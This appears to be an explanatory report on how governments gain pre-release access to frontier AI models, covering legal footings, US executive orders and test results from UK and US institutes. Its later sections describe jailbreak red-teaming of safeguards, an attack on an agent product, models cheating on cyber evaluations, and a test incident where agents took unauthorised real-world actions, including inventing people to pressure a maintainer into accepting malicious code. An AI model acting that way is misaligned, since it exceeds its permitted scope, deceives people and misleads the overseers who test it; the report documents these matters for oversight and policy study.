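# Government access to frontier AI models before release: who gets it and on what legal basis

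## What pre-release access is and how it began

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at a given time. Pre-release access lets a government use such a model, for testing or defence, before its developer releases it to the public. Most of these models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States and the United Kingdom have tested them before release since about 2024, mostly by agreement with the companies. The European Union has written powers of access into law.

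Government testing of AI models before release began as a safety measure after an international summit in November 2023. It became a matter of national security in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Since then, governments have wanted the newest models for their own defence as well as for testing. The US government has at times tried to decide which other governments get access to them.

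### The stages of release

A model can go through four stages. During training, the developer is still adjusting the model and can share unfinished versions. After training, the model may stay inside the company while staff test and use it. The developer may then share it with selected partners, such as software firms or banks, under restrictions. The last stage is release to the public, which some models never reach.

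Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several points in development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

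"Before release" can mean before or after a developer's trusted partners receive a model. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may volunteer certain models for a 30-day government review before "other trusted partners" receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government then gets access before anyone else outside the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access much later. It began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, when approved partners already had the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Both models went only to vetted users, so ENISA's access was still literally "pre-release", but it came too late to affect the launch.

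### Why governments ask and why developers agree

The British government set out its reasons for founding a testing institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and ministers expected its tests to work as an early warning system. Most testing at the time took place inside the companies, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A company can check whether its model explains published chemistry, but it has a harder time judging how much the model would help with a weapon whose design is secret.

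A government that has a model some weeks before anyone else can also use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks before attackers have the tool. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, saying it wanted US systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

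Early testing can also lead a developer to change the model. Safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, are easiest to change before launch. eWeek reported that government testers tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and that Anthropic changed them in response to what the testers found. A review after launch can still find faults, but users have the faulty version until it is fixed.

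Some agencies want to use the model themselves. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This motive can conflict with the others, because an agency that hopes to exploit a software flaw has a reason to leave it unrepaired and to want fewer people to have the model that finds it.

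Developers benefit from giving governments early access because government testers bring expertise that a company lacks, and their findings can improve the product. There may also be commercial benefits. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, suggests that early access for the US government could help a developer win government business, and that the status of trusted partner is valuable in itself.

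For companies, the drawbacks are delay, exposure and the risk of leaks. Chatham House noted that the review period in Executive Order 14409 reportedly shrank from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, which suggests that a few weeks matter a lot in this market. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and internal attack test results. It added that a government store of such details would attract hackers. Companies also worry about what the tester might do with the findings. RUSI reported that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The British government had given its own institute no regulatory role and no responsibility for release decisions, which probably made it easier for companies to agree.

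### Four footings for access

Governments can gain pre-release access through a company's consent, a contract, a statutory power, or pressure. Which of these applies matters most when the company would rather refuse.

The most common basis for pre-release access is the developer's consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute that later became CAISI. The memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a developer can stop giving access under these terms without having to justify it. Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first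 giving it to the British institute, although comparable US organisations did get it. The Next Web, relaying the Financial Times, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason.

A contract gives the government rights as a customer. An agency that buys a model can bargain over when it receives the model, what tests it may run and what it may use the model for. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. According to Chatham House, it also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The memorandum uses the government's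 purchasing power to influence the terms of use, but a right to test a model before release would need its own contract clause.

A statutory power lets a government demand access whether or not the developer agrees. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example. Under Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office may request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models and may evaluate the models itself or with help from independent experts. RUSI contrasted this published legal basis with the American order, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see.

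Pressure means that a government obtains cooperation by using, or being able to use, a power created for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The dispute concerned a suspected way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off every customer. Two weeks later the government let it supply Mythos 5 to a chosen group of US companies and agencies, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive, according to Chatham House. Export controls restrict who may receive a product and do not give the government a right to test it, but a company that has just lost all its customers for a model will be reluctant to refuse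 a request for a preview. In late June, soon after Anthropic had to cut off its customers, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company grants access freely or under pressure. Executive Order 14409 describes a voluntary scheme, but RUSI argued that a government can also command what a company offers voluntarily, and that Anthropic had little room to refuse because the Pentagon had earlier labelled it a "supply chain risk". That argument is persuasive for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but harder to apply to the 2024 agreements, which the companies signed before these events. The White House finished its detailed framework for the scheme in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders cannot check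 what a company gives up by declining.

### From Bletchley to Mythos

The idea of routine government testing took shape at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued there that the public should not rely on AI companies to "mark their own homework", as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading developers and agreed a statement on testing. China did not take part in that session.

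The statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more modest than its reputation suggests. The participants agreed that tests should take place before and after deployment and should cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", and they planned to share results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the models would be used. The statement did not oblige companies to hand over their models. Its emphasis on the home country left Britain in a weak position from the start, since most frontier developers were American.

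The companies made a looser promise at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine listed those that agreed to "deepen" government access to their future models before release: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI took part in the session but was not on that list. It signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, along with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

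Two governments set up testing bodies that same week. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a small expert unit, into the AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute within NIST to support work that President Biden had assigned to the department in an executive order days earlier (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The British institute soon reported in its third progress report that it had begun testing models before deployment. The two institutes also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them (AI Safety Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*).

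Both institutes survived a shift in the political mood, but their new names dropped the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept the US institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. RUSI interpreted the changes as part of a general move toward treating frontier AI as a security matter.

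Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 sped that move up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to 11 large companies and foundations and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

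These were a developer's statements about its own product, but later evidence makes it hard to believe some observers' view that the restricted release was a publicity stunt. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

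Mythos made early access more valuable. Officials can learn something about the future from a test report on a chatbot, but reading it a month late does little harm. A model that finds thousands of exploitable flaws is itself useful to whoever has it first, and it becomes less useful to defenders once attackers have something similar. Governments could also now compete for access. Within about three weeks, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120. An official cited the danger of misuse and a shortage of computing power, including for the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

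RUSI saw less of a change, pointing out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in phases as early as 2019, also out of concern about misuse. That is a fair description of how developers behave, but in 2026 the US government newly began to take positions on who else could have a model, first private firms and then allied states. The table shows where the main governments stood by late 2026.

| Government | Body that tests | Footing of its access |
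| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | CAISI, with experts from other agencies; the NSA helps run the scheme under Executive Order 14409 | Consent, with export controls and purchasing power in the background |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Consent |
| European Union | AI Office; ENISA for cybersecurity | Statutory power for the AI Office; consent for ENISA |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Legal duty on providers to register many public AI services before launch |

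## What testers receive and what their tests have found

Most government tests of unreleased models last days or weeks, and the developer decides much of what the testers can see. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, is still a useful guide to how the institute works. Most results published since then come from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

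### How an evaluation runs

AISI and the company agree on terms before testing. AISI wants companies to promise not to log its tests, because a company that kept the questions could train later models on them. AISI also limits access to each company's information to a named list of staff, and uses code names for the companies and for each test.

Staff then write and approve the experiments and even draft the report of results before the model arrives, so that they don't spend the access period designing tests.

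How long testing takes depends on what the early tests find. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If those tests show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend another week or two working with the model by hand to see if it can do more. For the most serious cases, AISI planned expert attacks on the safeguards and trials that compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. These can take several weeks. The three levels of testing could last longer than the 30 days that the US executive order allows if they are run one after another. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but in 2024 it had no settled way to judge how similar the two would need to be.

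In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI, as the two institutes were then named, jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their technical report (2024), staff began with practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and the software and then ran the full set of tasks. In many tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a proposed command. The software ran the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and sent back the result. This loop continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

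The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and they published a report four weeks later. Britain did not publish its biology findings. OpenAI released o1 that December, and the public report followed 13 days later.

### Forms of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI study (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may allow some retraining. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

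Ordinary queries show what a customer could do with the model, but they are a poor measure of danger because a refusal could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its protections blocked the answer. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, without the protections that make the model refuse. Anthropic gave both institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also gave AISI helpful-only versions and switched off some of its protections during testing, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

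Testers who can read a model's reasoning can see why an attack failed. Many models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic gave testers the scores that its filters assign to a piece of text. Testers can use either the reasoning or the scores to see at once whether a change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding.

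Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, its records of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. These internal documents saved testers time by letting them go straight to the areas that looked weak.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It shows what a determined user could get the model to do, and it can weaken the training that makes a model refuse requests. AISI said in 2024 that independent testers needed access to fine-tuning. It listed fine-tuning among its own methods but did not name the models it had fine-tuned. Neither company's 2025 account mentions fine-tuning by a government.

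A tester who held the weights could run the model on government computers and study its inner workings without the developer seeing the tests. The two companies don't mention handing over weights in their accounts either. Companies and agencies publish very little about classified work, such as tests of nuclear risks, so it is unclear whether testers receive weights for it.

The known cases of deep access therefore involve two companies and two governments. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI cautioned that some of the flaws its testers found would be much harder for an outsider to reach, because the testers had help that no real attacker would have, including an exemption from the system that bans suspicious accounts.

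### The joint tests of 2024

The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed an agreement between US AISI and UK AISI that spring. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with others already on the market. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the Claude results, and a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers o1. The models are long out of date, but the reports give more detail about method than most later ones.

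| Model | Tester and tasks | Score | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: hacking challenges at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
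| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: hacking challenges at non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK: hacking challenges at apprentice level | 46% | 46% |

Most of these differences are small. The American test of o1 had 40 tasks and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Scores of 45% and 35% therefore mean 18 tasks and 14, and with so few tasks the standard error on each score is about eight percentage points. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools. They built workarounds, and warned that a better-adjusted version might do better on many of the tests. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, read the model's attempts and gave their opinion on how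 realistic the tasks were.

Testing Claude without software tools would have understated its ability in biology. On its own, it did significantly worse than human experts in most categories of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When the American testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences.

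Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards. The American team got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The British team found that it could routinely get past them too. The o1 report includes no equivalent test, and the version of o1 that the institutes examined lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

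### Work on safeguards in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were working with developers over months, aiming to repair safeguards as well as measure them. AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI changed its systems in response before the next round. AISI sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to software fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and retraining of some filters.

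AISI concluded that the protections had become much stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they succeeded. This finding is more useful than a pass or fail because it describes how much effort an attacker would need.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two new flaws and combined them with an attack on the model itself. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it carried out the attacks on the released version, so the public probably had the flawed product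 for a while.

Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and had reason to present the cooperation favorably, but the accounts include specific faults, and the institutes have publicly supported the accounts. They also describe progress from a low starting point. In December 2025, AISI reported that it could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

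### Tests of Mythos in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models produced the most striking results so far. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those tasks test one skill at a time. To see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on another range, built around industrial control systems, where it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

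A few weeks later, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. A developer can therefore improve a model substantially after testing without renaming it, and an agreement that covers only "new models" might not cover such a change.

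Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support this, since GPT-5.5 also finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. But that is better evidence that a competitor had caught up within weeks than that Mythos was weak. The design of the test ranges is a stronger reason for caution. The networks were small and poorly defended, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how a model would perform against a well-defended organisation.

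Scores can also mislead when a model finds a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

### Why small computing budgets understate the risk

An agent uses computing power as it works, and testers measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most tests limit tokens to keep costs down and make models comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows how much that limit affects the result. The institute's researchers gave models increasing token budgets on the same tasks and recorded how the scores rose.

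About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. No model finished the 32-step company network task with less than 30 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens also improved scores on software engineering tests by about 25%. On a test of medical conversations, however, extra tokens soon stopped helping. AISI thinks computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

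The reason lies in the length of the tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0.

If a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking those are often the most important.

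AISI expressed the effect on the best models as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon for the leading models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is less certain, because the longest task in the set in May 2026 was 12 hours long, so the estimate probably extends beyond anything AISI had measured. It is still clear that more tokens lengthened the horizon. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a low token limit will underestimate each new generation by more.

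AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, and scores were still rising at that limit. This is a serious problem for a test that lasts a few weeks, since ten attempts by one model on one range could already use a billion tokens. More computers let testers run many attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single long attempt, because each step depends on the one before. If the developer hosts the model, the number of tokens it is willing to supply is also an important term of access. Attackers have no deadline, and as tokens become cheaper, more people can afford to use abilities that were too expensive at launch.

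A low score in a short test should therefore count as a minimum estimate of the model's ability unless testers can show that more tokens had stopped improving the score. AISI now tests at several token limits and is trying to predict results at high limits from runs at lower ones. If those predictions prove reliable, a few weeks may be enough for many hacking tests. Some dangers may still appear only with longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged while Anthropic's own staff were using it, after the initial checks.

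### Whether a test has changed or delayed a release

Government tests have changed what companies released, as the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 show.

There is no public case of a government test delaying a release. Neither company's 2025 account mentions a postponement. The two 2024 reports say their results should not be taken to show whether a model is safe or appropriate to release, and AISI wrote that year that the science was too young for tests to certify safety. Anthropic presented the restricted release of Mythos Preview as its own decision, and the US order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came after their launch.

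The evidence indicates that testers influence safeguards, but it does not show that they influence release timing. Companies rarely announce launch dates far ahead, so outsiders might not notice if a tester's finding delayed a model by two weeks.

### The security cost of access

Deeper access helps testers find faults, but it also gives thieves and spies more targets. Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers in an Access-Risk Matrix, based on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. The rows list kinds of access, from simple queries to the computers that run the model, and the columns list dangers, such as theft of the model, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack significantly easier, and "low" means that it contributes only a little or indirectly.

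The matrix rates the risk of model theft as high when testers can read the model's internals. An intruder who broke into the systems of a tester with access to the weights could copy them, run the model without the developer's filters, and keep it after the developer closed the tester's account. If the tester could only send queries, a thief would have to collect large numbers of answers and train an imitation on them, a method called distillation, and the rating drops to medium. To reduce the risk of theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers work with weights only in a locked environment that prevents copying, that someone review logs of each session, and that contracts require testers to destroy data afterwards.

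Permission to change a model's internals carries the highest overall risk, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects later users. Queries are among the safest forms of access, although they still carry a high risk of jailbreaks.

The study's ratings are expert judgments, described as indicative. Google supported the project, and the study covers private testing firms rather than government regulators. A government institute may guard its systems better than a small firm, but foreign intelligence services probably have more interest in breaking into it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company announced the model's limited release.

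The matrix covers people who misuse access, but not models that misbehave during a test. An example of such misbehaviour emerged in July 2026. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and keeping the developers' cyber filters off to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

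AISI's security team stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and nobody had been monitoring the runs live. A faulty task description was part of the cause, because in some runs it led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs the agent had correct instructions and still went outside the intended task. A private testing firm had a related problem with Claude. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while its instructions described a closed simulation.

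AISI has since added live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. But real attackers use the open internet, so a test without it may again make a model look less capable than it is.

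## The United States: voluntary agreements and a secret framework

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with individual developers. Since June 2026, the US government has also had a second voluntary scheme, whose rules it has refused to publish. The director of the NSA has the main say over which models it covers, and a White House office handles the lists of outsiders who may use them early.

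### CAISI's agreements with developers

The August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic covered research as well as access. NIST and the companies were to study how to measure a model's abilities and dangers, and how to reduce those dangers. The US institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.

The two companies have since renegotiated those terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the partnerships as ongoing, under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST said the new versions reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not list the changes in its announcement.

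The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST said developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This goes a little further than the mandate the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI when it renamed the institute, which was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations.

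The two 2024 memoranda were not binding. NIST's announcement of the 2026 deals calls them "agreements" and doesn't describe their legal form. The Congressional Research Service identified two weaknesses in the 2024 memoranda: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. After the 2026 agreements, fewer developers were left out.

Neither of NIST's announcements cites a statute. The most likely basis is NIST's founding law, which lets it enter cooperative research arrangements with companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also directed NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to develop voluntary standards for them. Federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research and development agreements, which are more formal and come with statutory protection for a company's trade secrets. These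 laws let CAISI accept a model that a developer offers, but do not let it demand one.

CAISI has no statute of its own, which leaves it exposed to changes of mind in the White House. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that lawmakers had drafted bills to make the center permanent but that none had passed. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. The center's name may also be unsettled. A NIST web page describes the same mandate under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although commentators were still using the older name in August.

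### The order that Trump postponed

In early May the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and the "pre-clearance" of new models, according to Axios. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the signing hours beforehand. The 22 May issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that he had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his own AI adviser, David Sacks. A person familiar with the discussions said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks also hated the order. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to risk the American lead over China.

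He signed a version twelve days later. The main reported change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The signed order still had the Treasury lead the work of finding and fixing software flaws, although some in the industry had asked why it should do so with little expertise in the area. A closer comparison would need the drafts, and the government has withheld at least one, dated 24 May.

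### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register published the signed order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. The Department of War was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. All three departments had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, which had signed its latest testing agreements four weeks earlier.

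Clause (a) requires a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see its own result. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but some commentators take it to include deciding whether a particular model is covered. The NSA director has the final say on either reading. The only criterion is skill at cyber operations, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the clause.

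Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they could give the government access, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. They could also work with the government to choose trusted partners to receive the model early. The stated purpose of the partners' early access is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and payment systems. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models.

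Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days is counted back from the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government itself counts as a trusted partner. Many reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), wrongly count the period back from public release.

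Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the period were counted back from public release instead, the government would get it on 2 October, a day after the banks. The order's wording therefore gives federal agencies a head start over private defenders as well as attackers. The wording does not fit a model that goes straight to the public without a partner stage, but the general release date would presumably count in that case.

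Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before its partners got it would still comply with the clause. Section 3 describes no test that the model must pass and no consequence if the government dislikes what it finds. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) points to the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, which left it unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends.

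Clause (c) is a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise not to restrict new models, because it governs only how officials may read section 3, and a later section of the order preserves the authority that other laws already give to agencies. The Commerce Department used one of those authorities, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

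Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", the standard opening of such documents. He cited no statute as authority to make a developer hand over a model. The statutes he cited define government computer systems or criminalize hacking and fraud. As De Mooy explained, a president cannot create mandatory rules or penalties by executive order unless an existing law grants that power. A developer could therefore ignore section 3 without breaking the law.

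In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new money and relies on existing budgets.

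### What is known of the August framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline with a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes an index of records that the government produced in a lawsuit. The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters anonymously.

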